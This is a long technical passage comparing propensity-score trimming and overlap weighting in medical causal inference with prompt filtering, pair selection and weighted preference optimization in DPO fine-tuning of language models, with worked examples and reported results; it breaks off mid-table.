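Researchers had observed overoptimization before they had a coverage theory of DPO. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it for policies trained against a separate reward model. They described true quality as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. With $b$ positive, quality rises at first, peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls. The usual explanation was that the policy finds responses outside the reward model's training data and the reward model scores them too highly.

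DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was not obvious that its win rate would also rise and then fall. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven penalty strengths, and found the same pattern. Under weak penalties, most runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, then deteriorated as the KL divergence kept growing. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest was more resistant, especially with IPO.

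Gao and colleagues' formula also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the data give stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall as $d$ grows than that they follow this particular curve.

For DPO and SLiC, the implied reward's accuracy at predicting preferences during training was almost unrelated to the quality of the policy, and the loss was similarly uninformative. One would expect this if the damage occurs on responses missing from the comparisons. But other causes can also produce a hump. For example, Rafailov and colleagues found that the smaller models' implied rewards closely followed response length. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization, but a bias towards some other superficial feature could have a similar effect even with good coverage.

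Later experiments have mostly confirmed the pattern. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes humped curves as common across this family of methods. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) compared several fixes on TL;DR over two passes through the data, using a stronger reward model to score the outputs. At a penalty strength of 0.01, every earlier method still overoptimized except one that penalizes the chi-squared divergence. The paper's own method, which reweights the comparisons, stayed at a much lower KL divergence and did not overoptimize.

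At a penalty strength of 0.1, the order of the KL divergences reversed. The reweighted method moved further from the reference policy than its competitors and performed better. A low KL divergence alone is therefore not a reliable sign of quality, which depends on whether the policy moves towards responses whose rewards the preference comparisons determine.

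## Trimming patients and filtering preference data

An obvious way to handle cases that the data hardly cover is to drop them. Several medical studies in the early 2000s dropped patients with extreme propensity scores, as Yang and Ding (2018) recount, but there was little theory about where to put the cut-off. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, derived one by finding the group of patients whose average effect the data can estimate most precisely. The paper's full title describes this as "changing the estimand". Both this paper and a shorter version, *Dealing with Limited Overlap in Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2009), recommend the rule of thumb of discarding everyone with an estimated propensity score outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9.

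### Deriving the cut-off

Suppose that outcomes have the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every kind of patient under either treatment. The difficulty of estimating the effect for patients with characteristics $x$ then depends only on

$$k(x)=\frac{1}{e(x)}+\frac{1}{1-e(x)}=\frac{1}{e(x)\,(1-e(x))}.$$

This is 4 when the propensity score is 0.5, about 11 when it is 0.1 or 0.9, and about 101 when it is 0.01. If an analyst keeps only a group $A$, which makes up a share $q$ of the $n$ patients, the lowest variance that an estimate of the group's average effect can have in large samples is

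$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[k(X)\mid X\in A]}{q}.$$

Dropping patients lowers $q$, which raises the variance. But dropping patients with a large $k$ also lowers the average in the numerator, which reduces it. To find the balance, write $K$ for the average of $k$ in the group, so that the second fraction is $qK/q^2$. Adding a few more patients, a share $\delta$ of the sample with a common value $k$, raises $qK$ by $k\delta$ and $q$ by $\delta$. The fraction then changes by approximately

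$$\frac{\delta}{q^2}\,(k-2K).$$

Adding these patients therefore reduces the variance only if their $k$ is less than twice the average among the patients already in the group. Since $k$ depends only on the propensity score, and in the same way near 0 as near 1, the best group consists of everyone with a score between some $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, where

$$\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}=2\,\mathbb{E}\left[k(X)\;\middle|\;k(X)\le\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\right].$$

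If nobody's $k$ is more than twice the average for the whole sample, the best choice is to keep everyone.

The equation also shows why a single rule of thumb works so widely. The average of $k$ is at least 4, so the limit on $k$ is at least 8 and the optimal $\alpha$ is at most about 0.146. A cut-off of 0.1 is optimal when $k$ averages 5.6 among the patients kept. Crump and colleagues tried a range of propensity distributions, from U-shaped to strongly peaked, and found that trimming at the optimal cut-off reduced the variance by a factor of up to ten. Trimming at 0.1 gave a variance at most 4% above the minimum, while trimming at 0.01 could be considerably worse.

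In the penicillin example, $k$ is 4 for the 800 patients without an allergy record and about 21 for the 200 with one. The average over all 1,000 is 7.4. The rule drops the 200 because 21 is more than twice that average. This lowers the factor multiplying $\sigma^2/n$ from 7.4 to 4/0.8, or 5, so the variance falls by about a third even though the sample is a fifth smaller.

Crump and colleagues choose the group using only characteristics and treatments, because an analyst who could see the outcomes first might, intentionally or not, pick the group with the most welcome result. They assume equal variances when choosing the cut-off for the same reason, but drop that assumption when calculating standard errors afterwards.

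### Heart catheters and job training

The shorter version uses the example of right heart catheterization, a procedure that directly measures how well a patient's heart is working. *Defining the Study Population for an Observational Study to Ensure Sufficient Overlap* (Traskin and Small, 2012) describes the data and the result. The catheterization study compared 30-day survival between 2,184 intensive-care patients who had the procedure within 24 hours of admission and 3,551 who did not. Doctors tended to use the procedure on sicker patients. An attempt at a randomised trial had failed because most physicians refused to assign the procedure at random.

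Crump and colleagues estimated the propensity scores from 72 variables. The optimal cut-off was 0.1026, almost the same as the rule of thumb, and it kept 82% of the patients, or about 4,700. It excluded 16% of the sample because their scores were too low and 2% because their scores were too high. Among the patients kept, $k$ averages about 5.4, and a yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 0.25, so the formula gives a standard error of at most about 1.7 percentage points.

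The gain from trimming depends on how bad the overlap was. In the catheterization data, Traskin and Small looked for groups of patients defined by a few simple splits, such as a threshold on one characteristic. None of these groups reduced the variance by as much as 15% compared with keeping everyone, and they concluded that keeping everyone was better.

Overlap was much worse in the data that Crump and colleagues used in 2006 to compare 185 people on a job-training programme with 2,490 people from a general household survey. In the year before the programme, the trainees had earned an average of about \$1,500 and the others about \$19,000. The optimal cut-off kept only 312 of the 2,675 people and reduced the calculated variance by a factor of 160,000.

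That number has more to do with the original target, the ATE, than with trimming. The ATE in these data includes the effect of basic job training on well-paid people who would never have enrolled. Crump and colleagues consider the effect on the trainees more relevant, and most researchers had estimated that effect from these data. For that effect, dropping people with propensity scores above 0.9 reduced the standard error from about \$2,580 to \$1,820.

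### Whom the trimmed estimate describes

A trimmed estimate describes patients who could plausibly have either had the treatment or gone without it. Traskin and Small argue that these marginal patients are the most useful to study, because doctors have no settled standard of care for them and most need evidence about them. But the estimate is little help to a hospital deciding whether to extend catheterization to patients who now rarely have it, because trimming removed most of those patients.

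Crump and colleagues describe the average effect in the trimmed group as a convenient summary that the data can support, and don't argue that the group is of interest in its own right. They recommend reporting this effect alongside the estimate for the whole population when the whole-population estimate is imprecise. They also point out that some decisions don't require an estimate for the whole population. For example, evidence that a drug harms one identifiable group may be enough to act on.

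A second complaint is that it is hard to tell who is in the trimmed group. Traskin and Small quote the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, who wrote that a population defined by propensity scores "is likely to have little meaning to other investigators". Their method approximates the trimmed group with a short decision tree. In a version of the job-training data with 297 trainees, the propensity rule kept 21% of the sample, and the estimated effect on yearly earnings was −\$2,509 (standard error \$819). The simplest tree kept unmarried people who had earned less than \$9,870 in 1975, which was 13% of the sample, and the estimate was −\$360 (standard error \$882). Traskin and Small take the difference as a sign that the effect varies between people. With standard errors this large, some of the difference could be chance, but it does show how much the estimate can depend on who remains in the sample.

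Economists still disagree about changing the target. Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap*, object that it redefines the causal question. They propose trimming the extreme observations, then using the pattern among the remaining ones to estimate what the trimmed observations would have contributed. This keeps the original target and avoids the loss of double robustness that ordinary trimming causes.

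The objection becomes stronger as studies get larger. The optimal cut-off depends on the distribution of propensity scores, not the number of patients, so the rule drops a fifth of the penicillin patients whether the study has a thousand patients or a million. If the outcome variance is 0.2, trimming reduces the standard error from 3.8 to 3.2 percentage points with 1,000 patients, and from 0.12 to 0.10 with a million. The target shifts by 4 points in both cases. That shift might be reasonable to accept in a small study, but in the large one trimming adds almost no precision.

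### Three kinds of filtering

In preference fine-tuning, "filtering" can mean at least three operations, each of which changes a different part of the objective. The classification below is inferred from the two literatures, and the studies of data selection do not use it.

| Operation | What it changes | Nearest medical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping prompts | The prompts that training averages over | Trimming patients |
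| Dropping pairs | The reward that training fits | Discarding some patients' results |
| Forbidding responses | The policies under comparison | Ruling out a treatment for some patients |

Dropping prompts is closest to what Crump and colleagues do. The training loss is an average over the prompts in the dataset, so removing some gives the others more weight. If the model could learn each prompt separately, the reweighting would not affect its answers to the remaining prompts. But a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so changing the mix can change its behaviour on all of them.

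Dropping pairs can change the fitted reward even when every prompt remains. Suppose labellers prefer response $a$ to response $b$ 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. A filter then removes half of the pairs in which $b$ won, perhaps because an automatic scorer considers those labels doubtful. Response $a$ now wins 84% of the remaining pairs, and the fitted difference is $1+\ln 2$, or about 1.69. Collecting more comparisons and filtering them the same way would not correct this.

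A filter that ignores the labels has a milder effect. If it removed half of all the pairs comparing $a$ and $b$, regardless of which had won, the fitted difference would still be 1 on average, though less precise. Crump and colleagues avoid looking at outcomes for the same reason. But the filter preserves the average difference only if the model can represent the true reward. Otherwise the mix of pairs can determine which response the model favours, as in Gopalan and colleagues' three-response case.

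Forbidding responses means giving them zero probability during training or generation. For example, developers could allow only responses whose probability under the reference policy exceeds some minimum. Removing a response from the comparisons does not forbid it, because a policy trained with DPO can still give substantial probability to a response that was not in its training data.

Unlike trimming, forbidding a treatment keeps every patient in the average and gives each one a recommended treatment. In the penicillin data, a policy could give the other antibiotic to patients with an allergy record and penicillin to everyone else. This would cure 76% of all 1,000 patients, compared with 68% if everyone got the other antibiotic. Estimating this 8-point gain does not require any data on patients with a record who took penicillin. But the question has changed, since giving everyone penicillin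 is no longer one of the options.

### Selecting prompts by preference variance

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts according to how much the model's own responses differ in quality. They define the preference variance of a prompt as

$$\text{PVar}(x)=\operatorname{Var}_{a,b\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big)\right],$$

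the variance of the predicted preference between two responses that the policy generates independently. If all the responses are equally good, every prediction is 0.5 and the variance is zero. "Are you an AI assistant?" is their example of a prompt with low variance, because nearly all the answers are versions of "yes". "How to hack a computer?" has high variance, because some answers refuse and others comply. In practice they generate several responses from the starting policy and score them with a separate reward model.

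They prove that the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance when the pairs come from the current policy. Training on a prompt with almost no variance can therefore change the model only slightly. But the bound is loose, since reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 lowers the bound only by a factor of 10. It also doesn't guarantee that prompts with high variance are useful.

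Guo and colleagues trained models on subsets of four preference datasets and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a similar automatic benchmark, Arena-Hard. Training on prompts with high preference variance produced better models than training on random or low-variance prompts. Selecting prompts by preference variance also worked better than selecting them by the reward gap between two responses, even when the reward model had only 1 or 3 billion parameters. In a separate experiment with the original labels of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance gave better results than training on all of them.

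This is prompt dropping, and like propensity trimming it does not use the labels. Crump and colleagues remove patients for whom the data contain hardly any examples of one treatment, whereas filtering by preference variance removes prompts for which the choice among the model's usual responses makes little difference. At first sight, losing these prompts does not seem to matter much.

However, "usual" refers to the starting policy. Suppose it complies with a harmful request 99% of the time and refuses 1% of the time, and that refusing has a reward 5 points higher. Only about 2% of response pairs contain one of each, so the preference variance is about 0.005. A harmless prompt with two equally common kinds of answer, whose rewards differ by 1, has a preference variance of about 0.027. Selection would favour the harmless prompt, although reward could increase much more on the harmful one. Filtering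 by preference variance can therefore discard prompts on which the starting policy has poor coverage of good responses.

### Selecting pairs by difficulty or quality

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) introduces Selective DPO, which leaves out the comparisons that are hardest for the model to learn. It ranks comparisons by validation loss, meaning their loss when held out from training, and keeps the easier half. The resulting models scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench than models trained with the other alignment algorithms in the study. Larger models did best with a larger share of the data, which suggests that difficulty depends partly on the model's capacity.

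The validation loss of a comparison depends on its label, and is high when the labeller chose the response with the lower predicted chance of winning. Selective DPO therefore drops pairs partly according to which response won. As in the earlier calculation, removing labels that go against the prevailing pattern makes the fitted preference stronger than the labellers' real one. Datasets often contain only one pair per prompt, so dropping a pair also drops its prompt and changes the mix of prompts.

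This would be an improvement if the difficult labels were mostly mistakes. To test this, the study reversed the labels of the 40% of examples with the highest loss. If most of those labels had been wrong, reversing them should have helped a great deal, but the gains were marginal. Some of the examples may compare responses so similar in quality that neither label is wrong. Others may reflect real preferences that are too subtle for the model, and dropping those moves the target towards what a model of that size can learn. The cut-off in propensity trimming similarly depends on what the analyst can estimate well.

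Pan and colleagues studied the quality of the responses instead, varying the chosen and rejected responses separately. Better chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, even when the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses stayed constant. Better rejected responses made little difference when the chosen ones stayed the same.

They explain this with a formula for the policy that DPO converges to. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses to a prompt. If the two responses in a pair are independent, the DPO loss is lowest at

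$$\pi(a\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(a\mid x)}{\pi_l(a\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The fitted reward is thus $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$, whether or not the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. When $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the formula reduces to $\pi=\pi_w$, and DPO learns to imitate the chosen responses. The independence assumption is strong, because whether a response is chosen normally depends on the response it is compared with.

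The formula shows how a quality filter changes the reward. Suppose that half of the chosen responses and half of the rejected ones are long, and the rest are short. The fitted reward then does not depend on length. If a quality scorer tends to mark short answers down, and developers discard half of the pairs with a short winner, two thirds of the remaining winners are long. The fitted reward is now $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) higher for long responses, even though no labeller expressed that preference. This is a problem unless the developers trust the scorer more than the labellers, in which case they should state that they have adopted a different target.

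These studies have one advantage over trimming in medicine, where the analyst evaluates the result only for the patients who remain. Guo and colleagues and the Selective DPO paper test their models on fixed sets of benchmark prompts that the filter did not choose, so a higher score is a real gain on those prompts. But automatic judges assign the scores, and their judgments may not match the preferences of the people who labelled the data. We therefore can't conclude from a higher score that filtering brought the fitted reward closer to what the labellers wanted.

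### Answering the prompts that were dropped

Trimming and prompt dropping also differ in what happens to the cases left out. A study that trims some patients makes no recommendation for others like them. Doctors can carry on treating such patients as before, and a doctor who applies the result to them anyway has at least the stated cut-off as a warning. A language model, however, still answers prompts like the ones its developers dropped, by generalising from the prompts that remained. This contrast is an inference from the two literatures, and none of the selection studies above tests it.

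A small example shows why it could matter. Suppose that 80% of prompts are about work and 20% are messages from bereaved people. At the start, the model answers each kind formally half of the time and informally the other half. Labellers prefer formal answers by a reward difference of 1 on work prompts, and informal answers by the same amount on messages from the bereaved. The model's implied reward for formality is the sum of a parameter shared by all prompts and a separate one for each kind of prompt. All the parameters start at zero, and $\beta$ is 1.

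| Training data | Formal answers to work prompts | Formal answers to the bereaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| All prompts | 73% | 27% |
| Work prompts only | 73% | 62% |

With only the work prompts, gradient descent raises the shared parameter and the work-prompt parameter to 0.5 each. The shared parameter also affects answers to the bereaved, so they now get formal answers more often than before training, even though their prompts were dropped. It is as if the study had excluded the 200 patients with an allergy record and the hospital had then started giving more of them penicillin because it worked for everyone else.

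Generalisation can also help. If the bereaved had also preferred formal answers, the model would have learned something useful about them from the work prompts. The UltraFeedback result, in which training on a tenth of the prompts beat training on the full set on benchmarks the model had not trained on, suggests that generalisation often helps on average. But an average score can rise while answers to one kind of prompt get worse. A direct test would use two held-out sets, one resembling the prompts the filter kept and the other resembling those it removed, and compare the model's performance on each before and after training.

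Patients outside a medical study continue with their usual care, and developers could do something similar for dropped prompts. The KL term in HyPO needs no preference labels, so it could include these prompts and discourage the model from changing its answers to them. In the example, a strong enough penalty would keep formal answers to the bereaved near 50%, still well above the 27% that their own labels would have produced.

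## Overlap weights and weighted preference optimization

Trimming at 0.1 counts a patient with a propensity score of 0.11 in full and ignores one with a score of 0.09. Overlap weighting replaces this cut-off with a gradual decline. Each patient's weight is the probability of being in the opposite group, which is $1-e(x)$ for treated patients and $e(x)$ for untreated patients. The theory comes from *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2014).

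Weighted preference optimization (WPO) gives each comparison in DPO a weight that resembles an overlap weight. The weight is larger if the current policy is likely to generate both responses. Neither overlap weighting nor WPO needs a cut-off, but both can change the target.

### How overlap weights work

Li and colleagues start from a function $h(x)$ that sets how much each kind of patient counts. If $\tau(x)$ is the average effect for patients with characteristics $x$, the estimand is

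$$\tau_h=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h(X)\,\tau(X)]}{\mathbb{E}[h(X)]}.$$

To estimate the average treatment effect weighted by $h(x)$, an analyst weights treated patients by $h(x)/e(x)$ and untreated patients by $h(x)/(1-e(x))$, where $e(x)$ is the propensity score. Setting $h(x)=1$ gives the ATE, and setting $h(x)=e(x)$ gives the average effect on the people who received the treatment. Trimming sets $h(x)$ to 1 between the cut-offs and 0 elsewhere. Setting $h(x)=e(x)(1-e(x))$ cancels the denominators and gives the overlap weights, which are $1-e(x)$ for treated patients and $e(x)$ for untreated patients, so no weight can exceed 1, however small the propensity score.

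This choice of $h$ also gives the most precise estimate, provided that outcomes have the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every kind of patient under either treatment. With $k(x)=1/[e(x)(1-e(x))]$, as in the derivation of the trimming rule, the large-sample variance due to noise in the outcomes is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[h^2k]}{(\mathbb{E}[h])^2}.$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $(\mathbb{E}[h])^2\le\mathbb{E}[h^2k]\,\mathbb{E}[1/k]$, so the variance is at least $\sigma^2/(n\,\mathbb{E}[e(1-e)])$. It reaches this minimum only when $h$ is proportional to $e(1-e)$. Optimal trimming minimizes the same variance with $h$ restricted to the values 0 and 1.

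In the penicillin data, the factor multiplying $\sigma^2/n$ is 7.4 for the ATE, 5 after trimming and 4.8 with overlap weights. With overlap weights, the estimated effect is 9.1 points, compared with 6 for the ATE and 10 after trimming. It is larger than the ATE because patients with an allergy record make up 4.5% of the weighted population instead of 20%. So overlap weighting is only slightly more precise than trimming here, and it changes the target almost as much.

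Overlap weights have another useful property when the propensity scores come from a logistic regression. Fitting that regression by maximum likelihood makes $\sum x_i(A_i-\hat e_i)=0$ for every characteristic $x$ in the model, where $A_i$ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others. Rearranging gives

$$\sum_i x_iA_i(1-\hat e_i)=\sum_i x_i(1-A_i)\hat e_i.$$

The left side is the weighted total of $x$ among treated patients, and the right side is the total among untreated ones. Setting $x=1$ shows that the two groups have equal total weight, so the weighted means match exactly in any sample. In the penicillin data, the ten patients with a record who took penicillin have weight 0.95 each and the 190 who did not have weight 0.05 each, so both sides equal 9.5. The match is guaranteed only for the means of characteristics in the regression, so Li and colleagues advise adding squares and interactions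 where these might affect the outcome.

### Two applications

Li and colleagues reanalysed the right heart catheterization data. Overlap weighting gave an estimated effect on 30-day survival of −6.5 percentage points (standard error 1.3). Inverse probability weighting gave −5.9 (standard error 2.5), and the trimmed analysis by Crump and colleagues gave −5.9 (standard error 1.4). Inverse probability weighting would need about 3.5 times as many patients to match the precision of overlap weighting.

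The paper's other application compares medical spending between ethnic groups in a US survey. The comparison is descriptive because nobody assigns ethnicity, but the weights work in the same way. The estimated difference between white and Asian respondents was \$2,458 (standard error \$576) with inverse probability weighting and \$1,302 (\$220) with overlap weighting. Under inverse probability weighting, one Asian woman with a very high body mass index received almost a third of the total weight of the 1,522 Asian respondents. The largest overlap weight in that group was less than 0.1% of the total. Inverse probability weighting also made the two groups' average body mass index less similar than it was without weights.

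The estimated difference between white and Hispanic respondents depended heavily on the propensity score cut-off. It was \$446 after discarding people with scores outside 0.01 to 0.99, but \$1,247 with a cut-off of 0.05 and \$1,166 with a cut-off of 0.1. Overlap weighting, which needs no cut-off, gave \$1,292. These estimates describe different groups of people, so we cannot judge which is correct from their disagreement.

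### A population nobody chose

Suppose that half of a population has a propensity score of 0.5 and a treatment effect of 2, and the other half has a propensity score of 0.05 and an effect of −1. The ATE is 0.5. With overlap weights, people in the two halves count 0.25 and 0.0475, and the estimand is

$$\frac{0.25\times2-0.0475\times1}{0.25+0.0475}\approx1.52.$$

Two related methods also give the most weight to people with propensity scores near 0.5. Matching weights set $h$ to the smaller of $e$ and $1-e$, which imitates pairing each treated person with a similar untreated one. Entropy weights set $h$ to $-e\log e-(1-e)\log(1-e)$, which falls more slowly towards the extremes.

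| Weights | Share of the second half | Estimand | Factor multiplying $\sigma^2/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability (ATE) | 50% | 0.50 | 12.5 |
| Entropy | 22% | 1.33 | 6.9 |
| Overlap | 16% | 1.52 | 6.7 |
| Matching | 9% | 1.73 | 7.0 |

Matsouaka and Zhou (2020), in *Causal inference in absence of positivity*, describe overlap, matching and entropy weights as targeting the same population, the patients for whom either treatment is plausible. In this example the three weights give almost equally precise estimates, but their estimands range from 1.33 to 1.73, so the description is only loosely true when effects vary.

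The usual argument for these weights, like Traskin and Small's argument for trimming, is that the most useful patients to study are those whose treatment is still an open question. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved* that randomised trials require the same kind of uncertainty. Li and colleagues add that the ATE compares treating everyone with treating no one, which is rarely a realistic choice in medicine. Matsouaka and Zhou give the example of a breastfeeding study whose target population includes women who cannot breastfeed, which makes the average effect over that population unhelpful.

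This defence is strongest for structural violations, where no treatment decision depends on the missing effect. As with trimming, it is weaker when the question is whether doctors should give a treatment to more of the patients who now rarely get it.

Critics object that nobody chose the overlap population in advance. *A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection* (2024) notes that this population, like a trimmed group, can also be hard to describe. *Using Balancing Weights to Target the Treatment Effect on the Treated* (2022) contrasts the overlap population with the people who received the treatment, a well-defined group that analysts are often more interested in. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Average treatment effect on the treated, under lack of positivity* that overlap weights generally recover the effect on that group only if the effect is the same for everyone.

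*Overlap, matching, or entropy weights* (Matsouaka, Liu and Zhou, 2022) reports a simulation of 10,000 people whose treatment effects varied with their characteristics. Its two versions differed only in how common the treatment was. The ATE was 54.75 in both, but the overlap-weighted effect was 69.87 when 17% of people received the treatment and 38.79 when 83% did. The overlap population tends to resemble the treated when treatment is rare and the untreated when it is common. Two hospitals with identical patients and equally effective drugs could therefore estimate different overlap-weighted effects because their doctors prescribe differently.

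The population also depends on the analyst's propensity model. Li and colleagues observe that estimated scores move towards 0 and 1 as a model becomes more predictive. Adding characteristics can therefore shift weight between patients even though nothing about their treatment has changed. Li and colleagues accept this kind of dependence because they consider the overlap population of clinical interest. Crump and colleagues had already derived large-sample results for the same weights in 2006, but they saw this population, like the trimmed one, as only a convenience.

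Researchers can also estimate the overlap-weighted effect without intending to. Lu and colleagues describe work showing that, in a linear regression of the outcome on treatment and the propensity score, the coefficient on treatment converges to this effect even if the outcome model is wrong. Reporting that coefficient as "the effect of treatment" therefore changes the target without saying so. The change makes no difference if the effect is the same for everyone, or if everyone has the same propensity score, as in a simple randomised trial. Otherwise, Lu and colleagues recommend comparing the ATE and overlap-weighted estimates and treating a large gap as a reason to reconsider which one matters.

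### Weighting comparisons by the current policy

DPO gives every comparison the same weight, including comparisons between responses that the model would never write. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, propose a correction based on a thought experiment. Imagine that the current policy writes new pairs of responses and we keep a pair only if the preference dataset already contains it, along with its label. Each pair in the dataset would then turn up in proportion to the probability that the policy writes both responses. Running DPO on the pairs we kept would amount to multiplying each pair's term in the DPO loss by

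$$\pi(a_+\mid x)\,\pi(a_-\mid x).$$

Training treats the two weights as constants when it computes the gradient, because otherwise the policy could reduce the loss by making the compared responses less likely.

Whole-response probabilities are too small and variable to use directly. If the tokens of one 100-token response have a typical probability of 0.6 and those of another have 0.5, the first response is about 80 million times as likely as the second. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which reduces the ratio to 1.2. Because a model is more confident on some prompts than others, they also divide each token's probability by the expected probability of a token that the policy samples at that point. These steps make training stable, but the weights no longer match the thought experiment.

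The main experiments used about 63,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, in which other models wrote the responses. In a "hybrid" setting, the starting model wrote five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4-turbo wrote a sixth and then scored all six. The figures below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, averaged over five runs.

| Starting model and data | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, other models' responses | 20.6% | 24.4% |
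| Llama 3 8B, other models' responses | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| Mistral 7B, hybrid | 37.9% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, hybrid | 44.2% | 45.8% |

Standard deviations across runs range from 0.5 to 1.7 points, so the gains on other models' responses are clear, while the last gain is small. The adjustment for confidence accounts for much of the benefit. Without it, WPO reached only 22.0% with Mistral. Average MT-Bench scores hardly changed, though WPO won about 60% of direct comparisons with DPO on that benchmark in the first setting. The weighting also improved results with other losses, raising IPO from 25.0% to 29.4%.

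Switching from other models' responses to the hybrid data raised Mistral's DPO score by 17 points, while WPO's weights added about 4. Part of the 17-point gain may come from the GPT-4-turbo responses and scores rather than from the model's own responses. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO does not close the gap between old and fresh data.

### Why WPO weights are not importance weights

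WPO leaves out the denominator of an importance weight, the response's probability under the policy that generated the data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that WPO is therefore a correct adjustment only if the data came from a uniform policy, which gives every response the same probability.

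The thought experiment leaves out how pairs got into the dataset, so this assumption is easy to miss. A real dataset contains more pairs from regions where the original policy often wrote responses. Weighting those pairs by the current policy's probability counts popular responses twice, because they appear more often in the data and also get higher weights.

Suppose a policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the data came from that same policy. The true importance weights would all be 1, so no correction is necessary. Of the pairs with two different responses, 67% compare the first with the second, 22% the first with the third and 11% the second with the third. Weighting by whole-response probabilities changes these shares to 88%, 10% and 2%.

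Developers who lack the original policy's probabilities cannot compute the correct weight, and Ackermann and colleagues concede that assuming a uniform policy may then be reasonable. Despite their objection, they also found that WPO consistently outperformed DPO in their experiments. A weight can evidently be useful without being a valid importance weight, perhaps because it reduces the influence of responses the model is unlikely to write.

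Results outside chat are mixed. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech*, trained a speech model to prefer real recordings over its own output and measured how many words a speech recogniser got wrong. The error rate was 3.87% before training. With $\beta=0.1$ it rose to 4.59% with DPO and 4.81% with WPO. With the weaker penalty of $\beta=0.01$ it rose to 29.78% with DPO and 25.57% with WPO, so WPO limited the increase but did not prevent it. All the preferred recordings came from outside the model, and weighting these pairs cannot add preferred examples that the model produced itself.

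Vu and colleagues define a separate weight, $4s(1-s)$, where $s$ compares the likelihood the model assigns to the target speech with the likelihood it assigns to its own output. This is the same curve as $e(1-e)$, scaled to peak at 1, but the resemblance to overlap weights is an inference from the formulas, and it is limited. In medicine, a propensity score near 1 means that hardly any untreated patients are available for comparison, whereas a value of $s$ near 1 means only that the model already assigns the target a high likelihood, which is not in itself a reason to ignore it.

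### When weights change the fitted reward

Consider a pair of responses in which labellers prefer the first with probability $p$. If the model's reward difference is $d$, the expected loss on this pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log(1-\sigma(d)),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(d)=p$, so that $d$ equals the true reward difference. A model that can represent the true reward can minimise the loss on every pair at once. Multiplying each pair's loss by a positive weight then leaves the solution unchanged, and with unlimited data all such weights lead to the same reward differences. With limited data, equal weights are the most precise in large samples because they give the maximum likelihood estimate.

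A misspecified model cannot match every difference, so giving one pair more weight brings the fit closer to that pair and usually further from others. Ackermann and colleagues argue that, for separate reward models, the best fit to responses from the starting policy is generally not the best fit to responses from a later policy, even with unlimited comparisons. Reweighting the pairs can therefore help if it improves the fit on responses that the policy will give.

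As with filtering, all of this assumes that the weight does not depend on which response won. WPO meets this condition because it multiplies the probabilities of the two responses. Zhou and colleagues also tested weighting each pair by only one of these probabilities. Using the rejected response's probability worked about as well as WPO, while using the preferred response's was consistently worse than WPO and, in most settings, worse than plain DPO. They conclude that it matters more for the rejected responses to resemble the model's own than for the preferred ones to do so.

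The loss suggests another possible reason, which is an inference and not part of their analysis. Let $w(a)$ be the weight of response $a$, held fixed. If only the rejected response determines the weight, wins for $a$ over $b$ count $w(b)$ and wins for $b$ count $w(a)$. The fitted difference becomes

$$r(a)-r(b)+\log\frac{w(b)}{w(a)},$$

even if the model can represent the true reward. The method has in effect subtracted $\log w$ from each response's reward, which favours responses the policy is currently less likely to give. Weighting by the preferred response adds $\log w$ instead and favours what the policy already tends to write. With weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the shift is about 0.29 in either direction. These two versions therefore differ in the reward they aim at as well as in the examples they emphasise.

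### Constant and varying effects

Weights affect a fitted reward much as they affect a treatment estimate. No source here draws this parallel, but it is exact in a case with two possible responses. Suppose the reference policy gives response A with probability $p$ and response B otherwise, and samples the two responses in each pair independently. A pair then contains one of each with probability $2p(1-p)$. Ordinary preference data therefore already weight prompts in the same proportions as overlap weights would weight patients with propensity score $p$.

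In the earlier example, $p$ is 0.5 for half of the prompts, and A's reward is 2 higher than B's. For the other half, $p$ is 0.05 and A's reward is 1 lower. A model that can fit a separate difference for each kind of prompt will estimate 2 and −1 under any positive weights. A model with one shared difference $d$ will set $\sigma(d)$ equal to the weighted average of A's two win rates, 88% and 27%.

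| Weighting of the prompts | Share of the first kind | Average true difference | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
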